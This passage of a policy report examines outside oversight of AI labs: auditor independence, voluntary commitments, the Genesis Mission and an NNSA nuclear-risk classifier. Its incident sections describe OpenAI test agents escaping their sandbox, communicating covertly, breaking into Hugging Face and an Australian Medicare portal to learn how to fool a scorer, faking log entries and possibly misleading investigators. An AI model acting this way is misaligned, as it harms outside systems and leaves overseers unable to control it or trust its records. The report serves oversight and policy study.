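| Who pays | Central pool | Usually the lab | Usually the lab | Presumably the lab |
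| Who receives the report | Pollution regulator | Lab first; the state and public get a redacted copy | Lab | US testing centre; state attorneys general on request |
| What a bad finding can lead to | Action by the regulator | Lawsuit and a fine | No set consequence | Referral to the attorney general; fines |
| Who checks the auditor | Engineers who repeat a sample of measurements | No designated body | State agency, mainly after complaints | US testing centre, through licensing |

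The AI laws and the draft all try to make auditors independent, and both states forbid payment that depends on the result. Under that rule a lab can't pay extra for a good report, but it can still hire a different auditor the next year. None of the measures assigns auditors at random, pays them from a central pool, or provides for routine back-checks. These features distinguished the new system in Gujarat from the one that produced false reports.

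### The September promises

The labs have also offered to accept outside checks without a law requiring them. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for embedding third-party evaluators in AI companies in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Anthropic committed to doing this, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

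An embedded evaluator could see more than a tester who receives a finished model for a week. The evaluator could follow a model through training, talk to the engineers and notice problems in models that the lab uses only internally. But someone who works with the lab's staff every day may come to share their assumptions. If the arrangement is voluntary, the lab can also decide which meetings and records the evaluator sees, and whether the evaluator stays.

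On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Meta signed the accord but has not signed the EU's code of practice. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026).

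The accord may still have some effect. A company that publicly promised the president an outside auditor would be embarrassed to have none, and the administration has shown that it can cause problems for a lab. But a lab that hires a friendly auditor for a narrow review could claim to have kept its promise.

These were commitments to future audits, and the new laws have not required any yet. Illinois's requirement starts in 2028 and California's register in 2029. The closest recent example of a completed outside check is METR and Redwood Research's inquiry into OpenAI's July incident, an investigation of one event rather than a regular audit of the company.

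### Who could do the audits?

The number of qualified auditors depends on what an audit has to establish. An Illinois audit mainly has to check a company's conduct against its written framework. A large accounting firm already knows how to test internal controls and could contract with AI specialists for the rest. California's AB 1405 makes it easier for accounting firms to do this work by letting licensed accountants follow their profession's standards on independence and reporting.

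Judging whether a lab's safeguards are good enough is much harder, and the federal draft would require it. METR, Apollo Research and Redwood Research have relevant experience, but few other private organisations have examined frontier models closely. Brundage and colleagues consider it infeasible for now to rule out deception by a lab, and a licence would not by itself change that. According to PolicyRisk, the FRONTIER Act would have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, monitor the capacity of the auditing market. Its drafters apparently recognised there might be too few auditors.

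The number of audits would be small. Tech Times names Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind as companies the federal draft would cover. If these four each had two audits a year, and each audit took ten specialists two months, the work would come to:

4 × 2 × 10 × 2 = 160 person-months, or about 13 people working full-time

The staffing figures are invented, but even tripling them would give a team roughly the size of the EU AI Office's safety unit. The difficulty is finding people with the right skills who are independent of the labs.

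Many of the people who understand frontier models well have worked at a lab, and that experience helps them know what to look for. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, and Miles Brundage, first author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, both came from OpenAI. California's 12-month rule would prevent recent lab employees from auditing their own former work, which is reasonable but makes the shortage slightly worse. Former employees may also still own shares in the lab. Illinois requires an audit report to disclose such conflicts among the auditor's staff but does not clearly prohibit them.

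Auditors also depend on whoever funds them. METR relies largely on donations and has said that it doesn't accept payment from labs for its evaluations, although it uses their free access and credits. Illinois would allow a donor-funded audit, because the Act permits the lab to pay but doesn't require it to. But donations are an uncertain basis for annual audits of an entire industry, and donors have interests too. An auditor funded by fees would have only a few possible customers. If it audited two of the four labs for similar fees, losing one would halve its income. The old system in Gujarat produced false reports even though a plant there had less power over its auditor than such a lab would, assuming the auditor had many other plants as clients.

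### Added capacity or another form of dependence

There is a good case that private auditors expand what the state can do. They can pay higher salaries than a government and compare practices across labs. If the law requires labs to hire them, the labs bear the cost. A signed report also gives officials a specific account to challenge, so a few officials could supervise work they lack the staff to do themselves. According to Saxena, the California Democrat Sam Liccardo says both large AI developers and safety advocates support third-party auditing.

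Labs may support auditing because they expect favourable reports, so their support is weak evidence of how they would treat an auditor who threatened a valuable release.

Under the resource test, an auditor's expertise counts as another partner's contribution only if the lab cannot take it away. In Illinois, the lab chooses the auditor each year, controls how the auditor reads documents, and edits the report before the state receives it, so most of that expertise counts as part of the lab's own contribution. The arrangement can make oversight adequate when the lab cooperates, at least for checking compliance, but it adds much less in a conflict. A lab that dismissed a strict auditor would still have to find another, and the first auditor's published report might make the reason for the dismissal obvious. This constrains the lab, though it could avoid the problem by choosing a cautious auditor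 from the start.

Licensing auditors would help because a lab could not replace a strict auditor with an unqualified one, but the lab could still choose the most lenient licensed auditor. To make auditors independent of the lab, the state would also have to assign them, pay them from a compulsory levy and receive their full reports directly. Illinois already has a way to collect such a levy, so it could extend the charge to cover the audits. A public testing body could then repeat a sample of the auditors' work.

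Random assignment works less well when only three or four organisations qualify, since some will have conflicts of interest with a particular lab. A shortage of auditors also makes the threat to revoke a licence less credible. If three organisations hold licences, revoking one removes a third of the country's auditing capacity, and officials may tolerate poor work to avoid that. The government would need enough testers of its own to recognise poor work and to fill in for an auditor it had dismissed. The US aviation regulator needed similar expertise when it delegated certification work to Boeing.

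## Investigating incidents with the company's own records

Auditors check a lab at regular intervals, but investigators arrive after something has gone wrong, when the lab holds most of the evidence and may have reasons to keep it private. Two incidents in 2026 tested how well outsiders can investigate under these conditions. In June, an OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the Australian government didn't find out until September. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an American company that runs a platform where developers share models and data.

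### How the Hugging Face breach came to light

OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, a set of exercises in exploiting software flaws. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they found a way to exchange messages and reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they got into parts of Hugging Face's live systems.

On 16 July Hugging Face disclosed an attack by an autonomous AI agent and said it had told law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. It had reconstructed more than 17,000 events from its own records but could not tell whose model was responsible, Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports. The bank-like firm in Dehghantanha and Homayoun's hypothetical case knew whose model it was using, whereas Hugging Face had no part in the test and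 had only the traces left on its own machines.

OpenAI noticed suspicious activity inside its research systems on 19 July. The next day it concluded that the activity was probably connected to the breach and informed Hugging Face. It told the public on 21 July. On 26 August it published a technical report, and METR and Redwood Research published their own joint report.

The technical report contains some unflattering facts. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym test, but the on-call responders advised that staff didn't need to stop it. On 5 July, after another alert, staff discovered that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service. OpenAI shut that service down, tightened its controls and resumed testing on 7 July, but agents were back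 on the internet the next day.

OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of these signals could have prompted an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) states more bluntly that the company missed several warnings or failed to act on them. None of this could have appeared in Hugging Face's logs, because it all happened inside OpenAI.

### What OpenAI showed its investigators

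OpenAI invited METR and Redwood in, and they agreed terms on 29 July, eight days after the public disclosure. Two people from METR and one from Redwood first spent two days at OpenAI's premises. OpenAI asked them back twice in August, which brought the total to six days.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) lists the seven questions covered by the investigation's terms: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how they collaborated, and whether the ExploitGym exercise contributed to their behaviour. OpenAI asked for the last question. The terms excluded four subjects that a regulator deciding whether to punish the company would want to know about: the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security compromise, the quality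 of OpenAI's own investigation, and its plans to fix the problem.

Within those limits, the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' work, including their raw reasoning, and a copy of the agents' main message board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. OpenAI first gave them only about 285 transcripts, which it selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the gaps, it supplied most of the rest. They traced 100 randomly chosen messages back to the agents that wrote them and concluded that the transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

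The extra records changed the account of what had happened. Early reports, including Fortune (2026) in July, said the agents were looking for answers to the test in Hugging Face's data. METR and Redwood found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack, mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. Many of them had impossible exercises, so they were looking for a way to fool the scorer into passing them. Hiding the answers better would not have removed their reason to break in.

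### What the investigators could not verify

According to The Decoder, METR had said before this inquiry that a thorough one would need complete transcripts, interviews with staff, automated searches of the training data, and the ability to run every model involved. METR got the interviews and most of the transcripts. It could not run the internal model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, and the terms of the inquiry did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

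The investigators also relied on OpenAI's word that nobody had edited the transcripts. They saw no sign of editing, but they had no direct access to the company's systems and had to request each dataset.

The agents themselves were a less familiar threat to the evidence. Some had researched how to falsify their own logs, and about 7% of the transcripts contained faked entries. The investigators found only small, obvious fakes but could not rule out more convincing ones, partly because agents had gained administrator access to the system holding the message board by 19 July, and OpenAI did not copy the board until 20 July.

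There were over a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of words long, which was more than three people could read. The investigators gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had attacked Hugging Face. These agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and they tended to describe the behaviour in the transcripts too charitably. METR says it cannot rule out that the agents deliberately misled the investigators.

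OpenAI also had some control over publication. METR and Redwood were free to describe the scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could remove any other information that was not already public. It limited the report to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while the private version had over 100. According to the published report, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions except where noted. That statement is a useful safeguard because its absence would have been noticeable.

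METR admits it knew a harsh report might discourage labs from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some judgement calls in drafting and editing. It stands by its conclusions. METR could lose access to the next incident, much as the auditors in the Gujarat trial could lose a fee.

### What public bodies could demand

Public bodies in the United States have stronger powers than METR, but the testing centre, which has the most relevant testers, has none. At the July hearing, Jay Obernolte told Kratsios that the breach showed how urgent the centre's work was, FedScoop reports. The centre has apparently published nothing about the breach.

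The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection and competition law, confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other labs. The inquiry reportedly began before OpenAI disclosed the breach. In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened a separate probe of OpenAI over the incident.

| Body | Role after the breach | Can it compel OpenAI's records? |
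|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood | Investigated at OpenAI's invitation | No |
| Testing centre | No published investigation | No |
| FTC | Industry-wide inquiry, begun earlier | Yes, through a civil investigative demand that a court can enforce |
| Senate | Hawley's probe | Yes, if a committee issues a subpoena; a senator's letter is only a request |
| Law enforcement | Received Hugging Face's report | Yes, with a warrant or a grand jury subpoena |

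Congress may use its power more from January. According to Lau and colleagues, Democrats and outside groups have signalled that AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents will be on the new majority's oversight agenda.

Investigators could get the records with a subpoena, but someone would then have to make sense of them. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that by October OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of data for other incidents, using around 7,000 dedicated processors. At that rate, the testing centre's annual appropriation of $10 million would last 20 days. METR's $400,000 in credits suggests that a public investigator would need far less to examine one incident. But no public body could realistically repeat the whole search to check that OpenAI had found every incident.

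### The Medicare portal

Australia had fewer options. On 18 June, or early on 19 June in Australia, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. It then got into the Medicare portal and retrieved non-public data there. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the following weeks from almost 100 pages of emails and messages that the government released in November. OpenAI's security team had documented the intrusion by 12 August, after a review of past test and training runs that it began because of Hugging Face. It emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September. In Australian time, that was 83 days after the event. (Counts of 84 days use the American date for the access and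 the Australian date for the email.)

OpenAI sent the email to an address for security tips from the public. Staff opened it about 36 hours later, confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard on 19 September. The 92 days between the intrusion and that point break down as follows:

54 days until OpenAI had documented it + 29 days until it told Services Australia + 9 days until the news reached the top of government = 92 days

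The 54 days are a maximum, since OpenAI may have found the intrusion somewhat before 12 August. The company had at least one good opportunity to mention the intrusion sooner. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, met Sam Altman about a week before the email arrived. Altman may not have known about the intrusion, but friendly contact between senior leaders didn't guarantee disclosure.

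Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 24 September. On 6 October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney and said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that Altman had declined to appear.

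### What a state without a lab can detect or demand

Services Australia could in principle have caught the agent, because the agent left traces on the agency's server. Albanese promised to examine why government systems had missed it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). CyberMaterial recounts that an earlier report by the national audit office had found the agency's management of cyber incidents only "partly effective". Better monitoring would help against any intruder, and a state can pay for it without a lab's money.

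But Hugging Face noticed an attack of tens of thousands of actions over a weekend, and one agent's brief visit to a statistics portal is much easier to miss. Kwon agreed at the hearing that the visit might have gone undiscovered without OpenAI's email. Even if Services Australia had caught the agent, it would have struggled, as Hugging Face did, to find out whose it was.

Australia could not demand much either. Its Cyber Security Act 2024 requires many organisations to report a ransom payment within 72 hours, according to Protiviti (2026), but that duty falls on whoever pays the ransom, not on a lab whose agent breaks into a system. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's digital intelligence agency, contacted OpenAI's local team on 16 September. The next day it helped arrange a call, to be held five days later, with the company's security staff in San Francisco. The inquiry could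 question Kwon because he chose to fly in, as an Australian committee has no practical way to make someone in California attend.

The police did not investigate either. They told the inquiry that nobody had formally reported a crime. HeadTopics writes that the agent broke no current law, but no investigation or prosecution has tested that claim.

The government was cautious about disclosure too. On 18 September a Services Australia official wrote that he would ask OpenAI to agree that neither side would publish anything about the breach without the other's consent. Officials may have wanted time to fix the portal. Still, when both the company and the victim prefer silence, the public depends on someone else to insist on disclosure.

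### What Australia has changed

On 10 November Albanese released 18 recommendations from a "rapid review" of the incident and accepted them all. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes several. One is for the government to "consider" mandatory, time-limited reporting of AI safety incidents. Another is to protect companies that report promptly, including about near misses. A third is for officials to explore a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that don't take reasonable steps to stop their models causing harm.

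The government also plans an AI safety regulator with "significant penalties" at its disposal and intends to introduce legislation in 2027. It is considering six duties for AI companies:

- keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment
- identify and manage serious risks from their models
- notify the government rapidly of incidents
- allow independent evaluation
- publish their safety and security frameworks
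- follow updated standards as the technology changes

None of this was in force by early December. The AI Safety Institute would carry out the independent evaluations, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government would find people able to test models and investigate incidents. The question is fair, because Australia is competing with Britain, the EU and the labs for the same specialists.

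The review had its own problem with independence. The prime minister's department ran it with several agencies, including Services Australia, whose failure to notice the intrusion was part of what the review examined. The government has published the recommendations but not the findings.

### How much a reporting deadline would help

A reporting deadline can shorten only the delay after a company discovers an incident. If Australia had already required notice within 72 hours of discovery, the period it sets for ransom payments, OpenAI would have had to report by 15 August. That is 26 days earlier than it did, but still 57 days after the intrusion. To shorten the 54 days before discovery, a law would have to make labs monitor their own agents. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI now monitors models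 in real time during training, and that this had allowed it to alert the state of New South Wales to a later incident within 48 hours.

The definition of an incident matters as much as the deadline. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Most of the incidents it covers involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, so the Medicare intrusion would probably not have qualified. Even if it had, the report would have gone to California's government, not Australia's. New York's RAISE Act will set a 72-hour limit from January 2027, but it too is a state law and doesn't protect Australia.

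OpenAI supports mandatory reporting. Kwon said it would set "clear expectations", since the company had been inventing its own standard for voluntary disclosures. OpenAI has now notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of such incidents, so a common rule would reduce both its work and its embarrassment.

Australia's main leverage over a foreign lab is its market. It can require labs to report incidents as a condition of doing business there and fine the local operation of a lab that hides one. The model that entered the Medicare portal was unreleased, so a law about products on sale would not have covered it. The first of the six proposed duties also covers development, but it would be harder to enforce when the development takes place in California. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, doubts that any fine would be large enough to worry such wealthy companies and wants their leaders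 to face criminal liability. The government also hopes that American labs will invest in Australia, which may make it reluctant to test its new powers.

### How aviation secures the evidence

US law addresses a similar problem in aviation. After an aircraft accident, the airline must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency. The airline must also preserve the wreckage and its own records, including the flight and voice recorders, until the NTSB takes custody of them. The NTSB decides what to investigate, can issue subpoenas, and publishes its findings.

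The NTSB relies on engineers from the manufacturer and the airline because they know the aircraft best, but it leads the investigation, excludes the companies' lawyers and writes the analysis itself. Its purpose is to prevent the next accident, and a court cannot use its report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, so companies have less reason to be guarded with investigators. The reasoning behind Australia's idea of protecting those who report promptly is similar.

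International rules also give a role to countries that don't build airliners. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty on civil aviation, the country where an accident happens normally leads the investigation. The country that designed or built the aircraft may send a representative, who brings advisers from the manufacturer. Australian investigators would therefore lead the investigation of a Boeing crash in Australia, with American help, whereas Australian officials had to wait for a phone call after an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government system.

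The comparison with aviation is limited because the evidence of an AI incident sits on a company's working servers, mixed with trade secrets and data on unrelated projects. Aircraft carry recorders built to survive a crash, and most accidents leave wreckage in one place. AI investigators may also have to check whether the model tampered with its logs, which aviation investigators don't expect of an aircraft. A preservation duty for AI would need to specify which logs a lab keeps, for how long, and whether it must keep a runnable copy of the model. OpenAI sensibly contained its internal model by locking it away, but this also prevented METR from rerunning the behaviour. Under a rule like the NTSB's, a public investigator would have had a say in that decision.

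### Speed and candour against independence

The voluntary inquiry was fast. METR and Redwood published four weeks after agreeing terms, whereas major air accident investigations often take a year or more. Other labs can learn from a quick report while their own agents have the same weaknesses. OpenAI gave the investigators raw reasoning that it normally keeps secret, and its researchers took time during a busy period to explain it. If the investigators had used a subpoena, lawyers might have sat in on every interview.

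The two incidents suggest, though, that candour depends on circumstances. By the time OpenAI traced the July attack to its own agents, Hugging Face had already gone public, a complaint was with law enforcement and discovery was a real risk. OpenAI informed Hugging Face within a day. Nobody was looking for the Medicare intruder, and OpenAI took at least 29 days to report it. The Hugging Face attack was also recent and serious, while the Medicare incident was one minor finding in a search of billions of runs. Two cases are too few to show which of these differences explains the gap in reporting times. But a regulator should worry most about incidents that only the lab knows about, and the record of voluntary reporting on those is poor.

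The power to compel evidence would add most on the questions that OpenAI kept out of METR's scope. OpenAI is the only source for what its staff knew in May and June and why they let the tests continue. Its account may well be honest, given how badly parts of it reflect on the company. CrowdStrike, a security firm that OpenAI engaged, helped validate the key findings, but no outsider without a commercial tie to OpenAI has checked the account of what staff knew and why they let the tests continue.

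Governments can use different methods at different stages of an investigation. A law could require a lab to report quickly and preserve the evidence, then let it invite investigators like METR while memories are fresh. A public body could use its powers later if the lab refused a request or the first report left important questions unanswered. The lab would have a reason to be open early on, because a good first report might make the second stage unnecessary.

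By the resource test, the United States has adequate means to investigate when the lab cooperates. If the lab resists, the FTC, Congress and the police have the legal authority to obtain its records, but the people best able to interpret them work at METR, Redwood, the testing centre and the labs. Australia can investigate what happened on its own servers. For everything before that, it depends on the lab's voluntary cooperation, and the planned law would change this only if a foreign company feared the penalty enough to obey. An agreement with the United States like Annex 13 could let Australian investigators take part in an American inquiry, but the United States would first have to create a body with the power to hold one.

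## The Genesis Mission: a coalition formed to build AI

The Genesis Mission is a US government programme that applies AI to scientific research. The Department of Energy leads it, with help from many of the companies whose models the federal testing centre evaluates. In the mission's first year, companies pledged far more to it than labs are known to have given to oversight.

### What the order set up

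President Trump launched the mission by executive order on 24 November 2025. The order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), compares the mission's urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's. It directs the energy secretary to build one platform that joins the national laboratories' supercomputers, commercial cloud computing and the government's scientific data. Researchers would use it to train scientific models and to build agents that test hypotheses and run experiments.

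The energy secretary had 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges, in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and semiconductors, and 270 days to show the platform working on at least one. More broadly, the Department of Energy (2025) says the mission aims to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade.

The order came with no new money. Trump made it subject to whatever Congress appropriated and told the secretary to find partners with advanced models, data or computing power. The department had to set rules for these partners on security, data access and ownership of inventions. The order does not require partners to submit their models for safety testing.

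Within a month, 24 organisations had signed memoranda of understanding, which usually record an intention to cooperate without binding anyone to deliver. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI, the same five companies that have testing agreements with the Commerce Department's centre. It also lists the chip makers Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Cerebras and Groq. In February 2026 the department added a consortium, run by the research organisation RTI International, to match members with projects and funding.

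The government contributes data, supercomputers, laboratories, scientists and research grants. The companies contribute chips, cloud computing and models, and some offer staff. Anthropic, for example, proposed a team of engineers to build tools for the Department of Energy's researchers.

### Pledges and deliveries

By the mission's first anniversary, companies had pledged about $2.5 billion in compute, model access and tokens (the units labs use to sell model usage), according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. About 15 federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion. The consortium had grown from about 40 members in July to about 70.

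Eleven companies announced pledges worth $2.4 billion on 8 October. MeriTalk's *Tech Giants Commit $2.4B in AI, Computing Resources to Genesis Mission* lists $1 billion from Nvidia and $500 million from AMD, almost two-thirds of the total. OpenAI pledged $200 million, and Anthropic and Google pledged $150 million each. The Energy Department had already announced more than $800 million in partner commitments in July. The total was only $2.5 billion a month after the October announcement, so the October figure must include most of the July commitments.

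The pledges are mostly credits and tools. The White House did not say over what period the companies would deliver them, how agencies would share them or how their value was calculated, according to The Vanguard USA's *Genesis Mission gets $2.4B in compute credits from 11 firms*. Anthropic and Amazon have each specified a three-year period. If companies value credits at the price customers pay, the pledges cost them less than the headline figure.

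The agencies' $5 billion is also hard to interpret. It covers research funding, data, computing and facilities, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Agencies Commit More Than $5B for Genesis Mission*, so some of it may be resources the agencies already had.

| Resource | Promised or requested | Delivered by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Company contributions | About $2.5 billion, mostly in kind | Some models available through the platform; no public total of credits used |
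| Agency contributions | More than $5 billion | Hundreds of project awards; no public total of money spent |
| Energy Department funding for 2027 | $1.2 billion requested for its AI and quantum office | Spending continues at 2026 levels |
| Platform | A working demonstration by August 2026 | A pre-recorded demonstration in July |

The platform has a single sign-on for all partner institutions and a gateway where researchers can choose a model and use it without a separate purchase. FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* reports that some of the audience at the July demo were disappointed to see only a video. The department has made hundreds of datasets usable by AI systems, although Darío Gil, the mission's director, says a huge amount of that work remains.

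The Department of Energy chose 278 projects in July. In October it announced 12 larger ones, worth $159 million, and six more small ones. The first-year total is 297 projects, according to the department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). Most are small first-phase projects that receive $500,000 to $750,000 for nine months, so it is too early to judge their results.

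Congress has not settled the mission's 2027 funding. Both chambers rejected the $1.2 billion request, and a Senate committee's draft would allow up to about $468 million for Genesis work across three Energy Department offices. Gil told FedScoop that the mission is "limited by funding" and cannot reach its intended scale unless Congress adopts it as its own.

The mission therefore meets Stone's resource condition only for a modest version of its agenda. It can probably support a few hundred projects, but its director doubts that its current funding is enough for its larger goals.

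### Why companies contribute without coercion

In Stone's terms, the mission has a development agenda, and its partners expect to gain from it. Nilanjan Sengupta, an executive at the consultancy Thoughtworks, says companies are contributing now in the hope of earning revenue later (Host, 2026, *Genesis Mission’s Unique Contracting Model Spurs Industry Contributions*). A scientist who spends three years working with one company's chips or models may want to keep buying them.

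The department also required teams applying for the larger awards to include an industry partner, and more companies took part in the first 278 projects than universities, national laboratories or non-profits, according to Wilkinson (2026) in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*. The direct payments to companies can be small. Siemens Energy led a $469,000 project on managing the electricity grid and received $120,000 of the money, while Los Alamos National Laboratory received $250,000.

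Political goodwill is probably another motive. Anthropic announced its $150 million pledge 13 days after an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation of the company as a supply-chain risk. Federal contracts bring in less than 1% of its revenue, and it had told prospective investors that its relations with the US government were a business risk, according to CoinGape's *Anthropic Backs U.S. Genesis Mission With $150 Million to Expand Claude AI*.

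A lab has less to gain and more to lose from supporting oversight than from supporting research. Giving a research team free credits may win the lab a customer, but giving a tester its unreleased model may produce evidence for delaying its most valuable product. The risk is also more concentrated. If one of the 297 projects fails, the others continue and no company loses much, but a single bad test result can delay a release on which a lab has spent billions.

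Labs still contribute to oversight, as they have for UK AISI and METR, when they expect to give up little or want to learn something. But a lab has reason to reconsider this help as the results become more damaging to it, whereas better results from the Genesis Mission make a company's contribution more worthwhile.

A government could try to link the two agendas by making the benefits of building AI conditional on oversight. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes that only developers who submit to oversight should be allowed to accumulate the advanced chips that frontier training requires. He also suggests that the United States, its allies and companies carry out frontier training runs jointly, with access to chips as a reason to join.

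The Genesis Mission has no such condition, and its leverage would be weaker than Belfield's because labs already buy their own chips and are giving compute to the government. But the department could make access to its data and laboratories depend on a testing agreement. That might persuade a lab that wanted those things to cooperate, though it would have little effect on one willing to do without them.

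### Comparing the pledges with the testing centre's budget

The companies' pledges are 250 times the $10 million a year that Congress gives the testing centre:

$2.5 billion ÷ $10 million = 250

This ratio exaggerates the difference because it compares a multi-year total with one year's budget. If the companies deliver everything over three years, the annual figure is about $833 million, or 83 times the centre's appropriation. The pledges are also mostly in kind, and cloud credits, unlike the appropriation, can't pay a tester's salary. And the $10 million excludes the free access to unreleased models that companies give the centre.

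A closer comparison is between public money for a single year. The Senate committee's proposed ceiling for Genesis work at the Energy Department is about 47 times the centre's appropriation. This suggests that Congress and industry can find resources for AI when they like the purpose. It still doesn't show that the centre is underfunded, because research across dozens of fields costs more than testing a few companies' models. The case for a larger budget depends on what the tests require.

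### A classifier for questions about nuclear weapons

The Energy Department has also worked with Anthropic on safety. Its National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the US nuclear arsenal, began testing the company's models in April 2024 to find out whether they could help someone build a nuclear weapon.

In this case the government, unusually, had the scarce expertise, because much of what makes an answer about nuclear weapons dangerous is classified. Anthropic could not judge the danger by itself. NNSA staff spent a year red-teaming Claude (deliberately trying to get harmful answers from it) in a secure environment. They then compiled a list of signs that distinguish a worrying conversation about weapons from a harmless one about energy, medicine or policy, in a form they could legally share with the company.

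Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into harmful and harmless ones. The NNSA had to protect secrets and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations, so they tested the classifier on invented prompts, of which there were more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier, the NNSA checked the results against the correct labels, and Anthropic made adjustments and tried again.

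In preliminary tests the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, it labelled 96.2% correctly. These percentages imply that about 73% of the test prompts were harmful:

5.2% missed × 73% harmful ≈ 3.8% wrong overall

So if the final test had about 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless conversations would have had a 45% chance of flagging none of those 80 (0.99⁸⁰ ≈ 0.45).

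Small error rates matter in real use because dangerous conversations are rare. To use invented figures, suppose that 100 of 100,000 conversations on nuclear subjects were dangerous and the classifier wrongly flagged 1% of the rest. The classifier would raise about 95 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so fewer than one in ten would be real.

Anthropic found false alarms when it began running the classifier on a portion of Claude's traffic. Some conversations about events in the Middle East set it off, and Anthropic corrected these errors by reviewing several flagged conversations together. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's own red-teamers, who did not know it was running. Anthropic reported all of these results itself, but the NNSA checked the labels, which makes the laboratory figures more credible than a company's word alone.

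Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, calls the project "security theater". She argues that a model can only be as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier is pointless (AI Now Institute's *Anthropic has a plan to keep its AI from building a nuclear*). Her objection is a good reason not to read 94.8% as a measure of how much danger the classifier prevented. But a model might also help a novice by putting together public information that they would struggle to find or understand. The NNSA's tests may have established whether Claude could do this, but outsiders cannot see the results.

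Anthropic gave up little by working with the NNSA. The work delayed no release, and blocking bomb-makers presumably lost the company no legitimate customers. Anthropic also gained knowledge that it could not buy, and it offered to share its approach with other labs. The NNSA still depended on Anthropic to run the classifier, choose how much traffic to check and report what happened. A lab could therefore end this kind of monitoring by refusing to cooperate, even where the state has the better experts.

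The government can endanger such cooperation too. After Trump told agencies in February 2026 to stop using Anthropic's technology, an NNSA spokesperson said the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with the company, according to *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026). The department has not announced what the review meant for the classifier.

### Moving oversight to the Energy Department

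Some lawmakers have held preliminary talks about moving the testing centre from the Commerce Department to the Energy Department, partly because the Energy Department has national security expertise and a computing agreement with AI companies. Transformer reports that H.R. 9363 would require a study of moving the centre out of NIST, but only to another part of the Commerce Department.

The move would help the centre most in testing for nuclear and other weapons risks, because it would work alongside people with security clearances and experience of handling weapons secrets. The department also has some history in this area, since President Biden asked it in 2024 to run AI safety tests in classified settings, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024).

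The national laboratories' supercomputers would help less than their size suggests, because the centre could not run closed models on them without the weights. The department's scientists also need the machines, so the centre would have to secure its own share of computing time.

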